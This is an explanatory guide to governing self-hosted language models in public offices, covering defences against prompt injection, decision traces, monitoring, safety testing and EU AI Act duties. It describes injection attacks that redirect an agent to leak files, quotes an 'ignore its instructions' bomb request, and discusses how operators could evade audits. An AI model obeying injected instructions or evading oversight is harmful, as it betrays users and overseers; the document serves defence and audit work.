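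If the letter contains a hidden instruction to send the file elsewhere, the model may well try to follow it. The software will block the attempt, because the plan contains no second email and the clerk never mentioned the other address. This protection works however thoroughly the letter fools the model, because the model can only propose actions and the letter can't change the software that checks them.

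Xu, Liu and Nakayama tested CapLite on 15 open models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, in simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks. None of the injection attacks succeeded with CapLite, compared with 2,322 of 13,935 without a defence. Choosing a stronger model would not have solved the problem, since 63 of 929 injections succeeded against the smallest Qwen3 model and 278 of 929 against the largest.

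The limits must come from fixed rules or a person. Progent, an earlier defence, has the agent's own model write the policy that software then enforces, and attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. CapLite instead derives its rules from the tool descriptions.

CapLite made the agents much less useful. With no attack under way, they completed an average of 28.1% of tasks with it and 59.4% without it. The drop was mostly because small models planned badly when they couldn't adjust the plan later. An injection can also still influence the body of a message, the final answer and any dates, so an office that sets appointments or deadlines would want to add dates to the protected fields. The clerk also has to keep documents out of the request, because an attacker's address in a pasted letter counts as one the clerk supplied.

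Limits outside the model don't always work. *INFUSE* (2026) tested its own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL, a code-then-execute defence, on five models and found almost no measurable drop in successful attacks. The paper limits this finding to those adaptations, which controlled an agent working through a command line. Narrow rules are hard to write for a tool that can do almost anything, so an office should choose a tool that only changes an address over one that runs any command.

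The timing of tool withdrawal also matters. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that an injection can't leak anything beyond what the task itself could disclose if software withdraws every tool an injection could use at the first untrusted document and never gives it back. If the agent instead reads a letter, looks up an account number and only then loses access to email, the injected message can go out before access is withdrawn. The proof assumes that the agent follows a plan fixed in advance, that each injection triggers a single action and that the attacker can't time the agent's messages. It covers only leaks, not other harmful actions.

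An agent that loses access to email can't reply to the letter, so a person has to approve irreversible actions such as sending a decision or stopping a payment. Dongol shows that the approval should cover the exact content. If a clerk approves only "send an email", an injected email can use up that approval and be sent instead of the clerk's reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, which is a reason to ask for approval only when an error would be hard to undo.

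### What a decision trace contains

A decision trace is a record of each safety decision on a request. SAFESHIELD's traces have five fields. For the citizen's question about the housing allowance, the record of the release decision might look like this:

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Which decision this was | Release |
| Policy | The rule, threshold or verdict that determined it | Support check, rule version 7 |
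| Evidence | What the check examined | Section 3 of the allowance rules, January 2026 edition |
| Outcome | What the system did | Released |
| Context | Request number, time and technical details | Request 48213, 10:42, model and guard versions |

SAFESHIELD also records decisions to let something pass. Without those records, nobody could investigate a harmful answer that every check had missed.

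The policy field names the rule used to block a request, which may not cover everything the user asked for. In one of the published examples, a user told the model to ignore its instructions and explain how to make a bomb, and the software blocked the request under a rule against overriding instructions. An office that counted bomb requests by rule name would miss this one.

If the citizen later complains about a wrong income limit, the office can use the trace to find where the error arose, which it couldn't do from the final answer alone. If the evidence field lists last year's rules, the office has to remove them from its search index. If it lists the right page, the model misread the page and the support check missed the mistake.

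The version numbers in the example are my additions to SAFESHIELD's fields.

 

NVIDIA cautions that NeMo Guardrails doesn't automatically record which version of a policy was in force, so operators have to record this themselves. Tool calls need a fuller record, and NVIDIA recommends logging the text that triggered the call, how the software interpreted it, whose authority the call used, what the outside system returned and what the model then received.

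Good records also let someone check the agent's behaviour with separate software. Xu, Liu and Nakayama used the logged requests to work out what each agent was allowed to do, then compared this with what it had done. They found no violation in 25,452 runs.

### Watching the system over time

A system that passed its tests in March may do worse in June because the rules have changed, people are asking different questions or someone has updated the search software. Traces help an office notice this only if somebody looks at them.

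The simplest method is to review a random sample of answers, including those that raised no alarm. If a clerk checks 15 answers on each of 20 working days and finds no serious error among the 300, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no errors in a sample that size only about 5% of the time. The office can then sample more answers in languages or about benefits where it expects problems.

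Automatic alarms can react faster. Suppose the guard normally blocks 1% of 2,000 daily requests, or about 20. The number would rarely fall below 7 or rise above 33 by chance, so a day outside that range is worth investigating. A sudden fall matters as much as a rise, since a guard that has stopped working blocks nothing. As NVIDIA points out, such a shift doesn't show whether the users, the model or the policy changed, so a person still has to read some of the cases.

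Users can report errors that neither method finds, though mostly those they can recognise. Each answer should carry a simple way to object and its request number, so that staff can find the trace.

Staff need a way to stop the assistant that doesn't depend on the assistant itself, and they need to have practised using it. A drill should establish who may stop it at a weekend, how long stopping it takes and what citizens see while it is off. To go back to an earlier version, the office needs to restore the old model, guard, instructions, rules and search index together, because nobody has tested the old model with the new rules. Afterwards, the office can use the version numbers in the traces to list everyone who received an answer from the faulty system and correct those answers.

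### Full logs and privacy

Logging a complete trace of the citizen's question creates a second copy of his income and family situation. The log also shows what each clerk asked and when, which an employer could use to monitor staff.

NVIDIA warns that its filters for personal data don't automatically clean the application's logs, so names masked in the conversation can still appear there. NeMo's tracing leaves out prompts and answers by default, which protects privacy but makes a disputed answer hard to investigate.

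A reasonable compromise is to keep two stores linked by the request number. The first holds the decisions, rule names, versions and times, and the office can keep it for years and use it for alarms. The second holds the full text, encrypted and open only to a few named people. The office should delete this text only after the citizen's time to object has passed, because nobody can reconstruct an individual answer without it. The law may also set a minimum retention period.

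Replacing identity numbers in a log with ordinary hashes, short codes computed from the data, gives little protection. Anyone who obtains the log can compute the hash of every possible number and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key is stored elsewhere.

### Updates and warnings for an isolated site

Buyers should check what a supplier means by "air-gapped". Cloudera's *Allowlist of URLs for Model Hub in air-gapped installations* tells customers who connect through a proxy to open their firewall to Hugging Face and to NVIDIA's servers, including one that collects usage data.

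A site with no internet connection needs someone outside who follows new releases and warnings, downloads the files, verifies them and carries them in. Rules against particular attacks are short, readable text files, so the site can update them about once a week. New guard weights take longer to test and can arrive less often. Guardrails AI has made imports simpler by publishing its validators on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and no longer requiring an access key. A site can copy the validators into its own internal index.

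Safety software can itself bring in an attack. At about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026, an attacker uploaded a malicious version of Guardrails AI to PyPI. According to *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, researchers spotted it within about two hours and PyPI quarantined the project. Another OSV entry, *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), describes a worm that steals login details and spreads to every other package it can reach.

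Formal warnings took much longer than the discovery. The first OSV record appeared about five hours after the upload, and the full advisory appeared on 19 May. MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), the entry in the official CVE catalogue of flaws, followed on 5 June. A site that imported only the CVE list would have learned of the attack 25 days late. OSV publishes its records as machine-readable files, so the courier can bring in a new copy daily and a script can compare it with the installed packages.

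Waiting a week before importing a routine release would have avoided this attack. But a fix for a flaw that attackers are already using shouldn't wait, so the site needs a faster procedure for urgent fixes. The internet-connected computer that downloads the files also needs protection, because login details stolen there can be sent out of the building even if the air gap prevents this on the isolated machines.

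### How well people catch errors

A human reviewer helps only if they notice mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
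|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating in fewer than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The experiment used a simulated system with many errors, so a benefits office shouldn't expect the same percentages. But its clerks will usually have less training in the benefit rules than these radiologists had in reading mammograms.

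Help from AI can still improve people's decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, though this probably refers to odds, since a probability above 10% can't rise tenfold. Wrong advice lowered accuracy below what people achieved alone. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports a randomised trial in public benefits in which a chatbot raised caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time.

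The design of the review screen also affects how many errors reviewers catch. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Reviewers who can accept a draft with one click but must fill in a form to reject it will therefore let more errors through.

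People over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its suggestion, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). When a model passes a hard case to a specialist, the specialist should therefore see the question and the documents first, record an answer and only then see the model's draft. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that users like such methods less than easier ones, so managers should expect complaints.

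Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact paragraph with the income limit probably meets that condition, because a clerk can compare two numbers in seconds, while a fluent page of reasoning about why someone qualifies probably doesn't.

No office can have a specialist review everything this way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends varying the oversight with the stakes. People would approve each decision that is above a certain value or affects vulnerable groups, monitor some of the others for exceptions, and check only the overall results of the rest. The last method takes the least staff time, but it reveals harm to individuals late.

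An office can also test how well its reviewers catch errors. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave benefits caseworkers chatbot suggestions of varying accuracy to see how these affected the caseworkers' guidance. A manager could do something similar by adding a few drafts with known errors to the review queue each week and removing them before anyone uses them. If reviewers catch only 30% of the planted errors, the office shouldn't count human review as a strong safeguard.

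### Who watches the operator

An operator that controls its own logs can rewrite them or switch them off. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that traces don't establish accountability by themselves, and they didn't test whether human auditors could use them.

Cryptography can make later changes visible. For each new record $r_i$, the software computes a hash that also includes the previous hash:

$$c_i = H(c_{i-1}, r_i)$$

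Changing one old record changes every hash after it. An operator who can recompute the whole chain could still hide the change, so the office should send the latest hash, a short code, to an outside body every day. An ombudsman or a data protection authority could hold these hashes without seeing any citizen's data. If the office later altered last month's log, its hashes would no longer match the ones it had sent. An air-gapped site can deliver the hash on paper.

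The chain protects only what the software has recorded. An operator could leave certain requests out of the log, or log them falsely from the start. Giving each citizen a numbered receipt makes missing requests easier to detect, because an inspector can ask for the trace for any receipt. Receipts don't help people who never know that the model processed their file. An institution that wanted to profile its critics could also run a second copy of the model with no guard and no log. An inspector could find that copy only by examining the servers and questioning the staff who run them.

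## Testing and auditing a local deployment

An inspector with on-site access can examine the model, the system around it and the organisation that runs both. Suppose the benefits assistant tells a citizen the wrong income limit. Tests of the model might show that it recalls such limits incorrectly. Tests of the whole system, including its search, guard and thresholds, might show that the search returned last year's page. An audit of the organisation might find that nobody is responsible for removing old pages. An office can pass one of these examinations and fail the others, so a claim that a deployment was "audited" means little unless the reader knows which examinations took place.

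### Why a published score doesn't carry over

Most published scores are for a full-precision model run by its developer in English. An operator's copy may differ in all three respects. Quantisation and fine-tuning can each weaken refusals without reducing general quality, so a score for the original doesn't cover the altered copy.

The same weights can perform differently on different servers. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, it also published a tool for checking that other hosts run the model correctly. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists reference scores and the settings used to get them, such as 98.4% on a mathematics test with up to 98,304 tokens per answer. An office that limits answers to 4,000 tokens so it can serve more people shouldn't expect the same score.

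The language of a request can affect safety more than any setting. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) includes grades for Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers to harmful requests in ten languages. GPT-4o judged 9 of 314 English answers and 129 of 311 Swahili answers unsafe. It judged another 94 of the Swahili answers invalid, which left 28% clearly safe, compared with 97% in English.

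Very small models often give answers that are too poor to grade. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five common test sets on 26 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Most of these tests give 1 point for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for an ambiguous one, and ambiguous verdicts dominated. A model that refuses half of all harmful requests and obeys the rest averages 0.5, and so does a model that replies to everything with gibberish. Shaik and colleagues also found that the ranking of models changed considerably with how they counted ambiguous answers. An operator should therefore report the safe, harmful and ambiguous shares separately. The problem is probably milder for models with 27 billion parameters, which write more clearly.

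### Test software for a closed network

An operator can test its own copy of a model with free software. The UK AI Security Institute's Inspect is a general framework for running tests on language models. Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combines ready-made tests with tools for attacking a model. COMPL-AI, from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, groups tests under principles of the EU AI Act.

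| | Inspect | Project Moonshot | COMPL-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | A model, questions and a scoring method | A model or a whole application, and a choice of tests | A model |
| What comes out | Scores and a log of every answer | A grade for each test | Scores grouped by the Act's technical requirements |
| Main gap | Ready-made tests don't cover local rules | Many tests need a judge reached over the internet | No privacy test on its list |
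| Upkeep in 2026 | New releases every few days in spring, and still active in November | Version 0.7.6 listed in February | Rebuild under way in March |

Inspect suits an isolated site best. It works with models that run locally through vLLM, Ollama or llama-cpp-python, and programmers can extend it to test a complete application. UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai* (2026) offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations and shows 66 releases between 3 January and 20 May. Because the software changes so often, an office should use one version while it compares models, or it may mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

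Many of the ready-made evaluations come from a companion library, which the London nonprofit Generality Labs now maintains. Its *Inspect Evals* (2026) explains how to prepare a machine without a network. Staff download the test data on a connected computer, using the same version of the library as the offline machine, then copy the folder across and tell the software where to find it. *Inspect Evals* recommends 100 gigabytes of disk space. Some tests also run code in containers, which staff have to download separately and copy across.

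Moonshot takes more work because an operator has to write a connector to test its own application. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* describes tests for false answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data and hostile prompts. The tests follow *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, guidance on whole applications from IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator. As supplied, the tests on crime, weapons and self-harm send answers to a guard model at an outside company. That model has only 8 billion parameters, so a programmer could probably run it locally. The privacy and prompt injection tests rely on GPT-4o, which an air-gapped site can't replace so easily.

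Moonshot's test of local knowledge has 276 questions about Singapore. An office in Lugano would have to write its own questions, whether it used Moonshot or either of the other two tools. It will learn more about its assistant from a few hundred real questions, with answers checked by a specialist, than from another thousand public ones. It should keep some of the real questions away from the people who tune the system.

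COMPL-AI's developers rebuilt it on top of Inspect, and it too can test local models. They warn that scores from the old and new versions aren't comparable. Nine of COMPL-AI's 27 listed benchmarks measure general ability, and one covers harmful content. Privacy is one of its six principles but has no benchmark, and INSAIT acknowledges that privacy and copyright are hard to test this way. A good COMPL-AI score is useful technical evidence, but it doesn't replace a conformity assessment, the Act's formal procedure for high-risk systems.

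Public benchmarks are also biased towards what is easy to ask. "Bench-2-CoP", a study summarised by humanxai (2026), sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the risks that European regulators had listed. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% unreliable performance, and none concerned a model that evades human oversight. This gap is serious for an agent that operates other software, though it matters little for a translator or a search tool.

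### Grading answers without a frontier model

Software can score multiple-choice tests automatically. For free-text responses, most researchers use a strong model to judge each answer against written criteria. An air-gapped office needs a judge model that runs locally.

Local judges can be good enough on easy material. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as judges on 534 answers that a person had labelled. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but several open models with 32 billion parameters or more also agreed closely with the person, as did Qwen2.5 14B. Among models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, only Qwen2.5 7B got past the first round. An office can run the judging at night, when it can unload its main model and use the whole graphics card for a bigger judge.

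The material was in English, with short exchanges and yes-or-no verdicts. Local judges do much worse when the wrong answer is the more attractive one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on pairs of answers like this, where guessing would score 50%. Qwen3 scored 46% with 1.7 billion parameters, 62% with 4 billion and 68% with 32 billion, while the much larger GLM-5.1 scored 90%. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed 32% of the smallest model's verdicts.

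A language model used as a judge may give an answer the same score every time and still be unreliable. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two local judges, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, each score 300 answers three times. The judges gave the same score all three times for more than 92% of the answers, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.34 and 0.28. The correlation between pairs of human graders averaged 0.97. Both judges also scored the answers too high, by about 10 and 23 points out of 100. The answers came from GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, and judges might do better on the kind of text an office produces today.

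Asking one judge several times and taking a majority vote adds little, because it keeps making the same mistakes. If the errors of $K$ votes have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges on the difficult pairs. At 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04. In their experiment, going from one vote to five raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Asking a model to review its own verdict can even do harm. Biskupski and Kleber found that this lowered the scores of nearly every judge they tried.

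Using different models as judges reveals disagreements but doesn't settle them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three local judges, with 27, 8 and 4 billion parameters, to label about 280,000 answers. All three agreed on about 22%. Three judges choosing at random between two labels would agree 25% of the time, though the comparison is loose because some of the tests may have allowed more than two labels. Stronger judges also disagree. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven safety judges, some of them built on proprietary models, and found an agreement of 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking steps, agreement was 0.095.

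An automated judge that errs mostly by passing unsafe answers is worse than one that errs at random, because it makes the tested model look safer than it is. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 answers, but in 13 of the 14 disagreements it passed an answer that people had labeled unsafe.

A guard model isn't a ready substitute for an ordinary model as a grader. Biskupski and Kleber gave several guard models custom criteria, such as harm to a brand's reputation. All of them did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary model, and ShieldGemma was close to guessing. But ordinary models sometimes refuse to grade harmful text, as Llama 3.3 70B did.

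The best remedy is to measure the judge's mistakes and correct for them. People label a few hundred answers, and the office works out what share of the bad ones the judge catches ($c$) and what share of the good ones it wrongly flags ($f$). If the judge flags a share $q$ of all answers, the true share of bad ones is about

$$\frac{q-f}{c-f}$$

If the judge flags 5% of answers, catches 80% of unsafe ones and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, the estimated share of unsafe answers is 3.8%. The office should make this estimate separately for each language. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a judge's agreement with a person about unsafe answers, on a scale of 0 to 1, as 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in text that mixed languages. Those figures are good, but they don't show how well a small judge would perform in Romansh.

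Staff can often do without a judge. A question about an income limit has one right number, and ordinary software can check whether a translation has kept every date and amount. If the site's rules permit, staff can also take the model's answers to public test questions off site and have a frontier model grade them. They should first check the answers for confidential text, which a fine-tuned model may repeat from its training data.

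### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails each independent test with probability $p$. The chance that it gets through $n$ tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that such a result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table applies the rule to a hospital that writes 50,000 discharge letters a year.

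| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Bad letters a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |

Many standard tests are smaller than any of these. Moonshot's test of medical advice has 25 prompts, and a model that passes all of them could still have a failure rate of 11%.

A few hundred tests will probably miss a rare but serious failure. If the hospital's model writes a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 letters, there is a 97% chance that 300 test letters will contain none. In use, it would write about five dangerous letters a year. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a pharmacist would have to check 30,000 letters and find no dangerous doses, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes per letter.

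The hospital can learn much more by testing the cases where it expects the failure. Suppose one patient in 1,000 takes a dangerous combination of drugs. The hospital collects or invents 300 such cases, and the model handles them all correctly. The failure rate is then probably below 1% among these patients, and below one in 100,000 letters overall. This estimate covers only the combinations the hospital thought to include, so it still needs a random sample of ordinary letters to find the others.

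The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. Thirty questions in ten wordings each are closer to 30 tests than to 300. If an office splits 300 questions evenly among six languages, each language gets 50, and a clean result supports only a failure rate below 6% for any one language. If the judge catches only half of the failures, 300 clean results support only a rate below 2%.

One failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. If the team fixes the fault and reruns the same 300 questions, a clean result mainly shows that the fix worked. The team needs new questions to estimate the failure rate again.

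### What auditors and certificates have covered

Most public audits have examined the organisation rather than a language model's answers. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies, and only three met all of its basic requirements. The faults included weak control over performance, possible bias and poor protection against unauthorised access. A benefits office with a chatbot could have all of these faults, though none is specific to language models.

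Some governments keep public registers of the algorithms they use. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only about 5% of the Dutch central government's AI systems were in the national register. Citizens can use an entry to find out that a system exists and whom to ask about it, and inspectors can compare the register with what is on the servers. But institutions write their own entries, and they can include an error rate only if someone has measured it.

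Companies are more likely to point to a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a firm, an outside auditor checks that it has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and set up ways to find and correct faults. Anthropic holds this certificate (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). This kind of audit can reveal that nobody reads the alarms, which no test of the model would show.

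The standard sets no maximum error rate. An office whose assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong could be certified if it had measured the rate, judged it acceptable and followed its own procedures. A certificate also covers only the activities named in its scope, and a developer's certificate does not cover an operator that downloads the weights and fine-tunes them. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope and the test results, including the number of tests and who or what judged the answers.

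### When the operator doesn't cooperate

Tests and certificates work best for an operator that wants to find its own faults. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, asks which controls would still work if the operator didn't want to find them. The paper classifies 20 mechanisms for governing a model while it runs: six that monitor it, seven that verify claims about it and seven that restrict it. Fifteen have commercial building blocks in use today, including usage records, output filters, rate limits and off switches. Two more could be ready in two to three years, two need further research, and one is speculative.

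Ansari then rates each mechanism against developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune the model, at three levels of capability. Nine of the 20 mechanisms are adequate against a deployer with low capability, and two against one with medium capability. Against a deployer that is a state, 17 are inadequate and three are partly effective: attestation (hardware proof of which software is running), signed records of tool calls, and rate limits.

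These ratings are based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and Ansari says that they do not cover self-hosted models. A second person checked the readiness ratings for seven mechanisms and agreed on five, but nobody checked the ratings for resistance to adversaries. All the ratings are one expert's judgement, and the reasoning behind them matters more than the counts.

By that reasoning, a small operator that hosts its own model is harder to control than its low capability suggests. Most of the mechanisms fail against a state because a state can run the model on its own machines, beyond the provider's filters, records and quotas. A clinic with one graphics card does the same. Seven of the nine mechanisms that work against a weak deployer are restrictions a provider's platform imposes on its customers, so they don't apply to a clinic that runs the model itself. The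 clinic's own filters and limits restrain its staff but not its management.

Two of the three partly effective mechanisms, rate limits and signed tool calls, are also ineffective against management. A rate limit works only if the operator has to go through somebody else's service. A signature on a tool call is convincing because the provider holds the secret key, but in a self-hosted system the operator holds it. The signature could still expose a clerk who altered a record, but not a director who ordered the change. Attestation remains partly effective against management because its key is inside the chip.

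### Letting outsiders in

A local deployment doesn't give outsiders access by default, but a law or contract can require it. An auditor who can only type questions can measure error rates but can't tell whether the office has switched to a more careful model for the audit. With access to the model files, the auditor can compare their checksums with those from earlier tests. With access to the logs, the auditor can pick 50 past requests at random, rerun them and check whether the answers match. Some will differ by chance, but a different model would change most of them.

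The auditor should bring questions the operator hasn't seen. If the site is air-gapped, the storage device used to bring them in should stay there so that no data gets out. Ansari cites aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate bodies because operators tend to suppress reports about themselves. A ministry's digital directorate is therefore a poor choice to audit a service it runs for the ministry.

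Remote attestation could cover the time between visits. It uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the machine's administrator can't read or alter:

1. The auditor tests a version of the system and keeps a hash of its software and model file.
2. The operator loads that version into the protected environment, and the hardware computes the hash of what it has loaded.
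3. The auditor sends a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old reply.
4. The chip signs the hash and the number with a key that the manufacturer built in.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the two hashes.

On an air-gapped site, a courier can carry the number in and the reply out.

Ansari estimates that attestation is two to three years from general use, mainly because the big providers don't offer it with their hosted models. That obstacle doesn't apply to an operator with its own hardware. NVIDIA documents attestation for its H100 and B200 processors, and a small model fits on a single processor of either type. The operator would still have to assemble the software, and an office with an older or cheaper card may not be able to use attestation.

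Attestation proves that a certain version is running, but this is useful only if that version was tested well. The operator can change the guard, the standing instructions and the search index without detection unless the hash also includes them. The proof also depends on the chip's manufacturer, which is usually American. This is awkward for a sovereign deployment, and a powerful state might obtain the manufacturer's keys.

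A chip also cannot attest to what happens on another machine, such as a second server that the auditor never sees. For models that run outside any supervised platform, Ansari's fallback is to govern the hardware. On a site visit, the auditor could start with the purchase records. If the institution has bought six graphics cards but can show only four, the auditor can ask where the other two are.

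## What the EU AI Act and other rules require of the operator

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the main EU law under which inspectors can examine a local deployment. Its requirements depend on the operator's legal role and the system's purpose. Separate rules apply to the model inside the system.

### Provider or deployer

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority. Public bodies can be either. Providers have far more duties than deployers.

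An office that downloads a model can be the provider of an AI system as well as its deployer, even though someone else made the model. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The developer supplied a file of weights, and the office added the chat window, the document search and the standing instructions, so the office developed the system. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so the office can be a provider even if it has no customers. It is also the deployer, because its staff use the system.

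An operator that buys a system may be its deployer or its provider, and the name the system is launched under may matter more than who wrote the code. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives a bank that uses another developer's CV-screening tool as an example of a deployer. But a ministry that has a translation tool developed and puts it into service under its own name fits the definition of a provider.

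A deployer can also become a provider later. The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which this happens with high-risk systems, the category with the heaviest duties:

- The deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already in use.
- It makes a substantial modification to one.
- It gives another system a new purpose that is high-risk, for example by using a general chat assistant to decide who gets a housing allowance.

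A modification is substantial if the original provider didn't plan for it in its assessment and it changes the system's purpose or affects its compliance with the Act. A provider that expects to retrain its model every quarter should therefore describe the retraining in the first assessment. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites a proposal by Hacker and Holweg that would treat document search, standing instructions and light fine-tuning as insubstantial, and heavy fine-tuning or removing a model's refusals as substantial. This scholarly proposal is not law, and its weakness is that even light fine-tuning can badly damage a model's refusals.

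When a deployer takes over the provider's role, the original provider must hand over its documentation, disclose known faults and give technical access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An operator should look for such a statement before building.

### The model has its own rules

The Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. As a rough guide, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations (single calculations). A developer that places such a model on the EU market must document it, give information about it to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the Act presumes that the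 model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also test for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

An operator that merely runs such a model has none of these duties. If it fine-tunes the model, the Commission treats it as the provider of a new one only if the change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the original training compute. A common approximation for training compute is

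$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives:

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| One third of it | 5 trillion | $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| An office's fine-tuning | 100 million | $4.8 \times 10^{18}$ |

One hundred million tokens is roughly 150,000 pages of text, more than most offices could prepare, yet fine-tuning on that much text uses 50,000 times less compute than the threshold. If the operator can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold falls to a third of $10^{23}$ for an ordinary model, about 7,000 times more than this fine-tuning used. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commission hasn't said whether repeated rounds of fine-tuning add up. This hardly matters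 for an office, because at one such round a month it would take over 4,000 years to reach the higher threshold.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now meet the test. More seriously, compute measures the work put into a change rather than its effect on the model's behaviour. If a small amount of fine-tuning removed most of a model's refusals, these rules would not require anyone to document it unless a regulator looked past the indicative test. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original developer usually stays responsible, though it may never learn of the change.

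### What an open licence takes away

According to the Commission, developers of open models don't have to write technical documentation for the authorities or for firms that build on the model, and developers outside the EU don't need a representative there. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory. These exemptions apply only if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage, and if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence wouldn't qualify, though Orrick reports that the Commission accepts reasonable safety restrictions. The exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk.

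The developer of a closed model therefore owes the operator documentation, but the developer of an open one may not. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that developers can often meet the publication condition with a model card, the short description that accompanies a download. These cards vary a lot. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, cite a study of 100 cards that found technical details in most of them but little on safety.

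One study covered the cards of all public models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face in September 2026, more than 4.2 million in total. Only 1,394 referred to the EU AI Act in a relevant way, and 1,129 of those contained statements about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or paragraph long. Many owners claimed to comply or passed the responsibility to users, but few explained how anyone had complied. One owner treated the Commission's $10^{23}$ FLOP guideline as a threshold in the Act. The study counted only explicit mentions, so a developer may have done the work without naming the law. Even so, an operator shouldn't treat a line about the Act on a model card as evidence of compliance.

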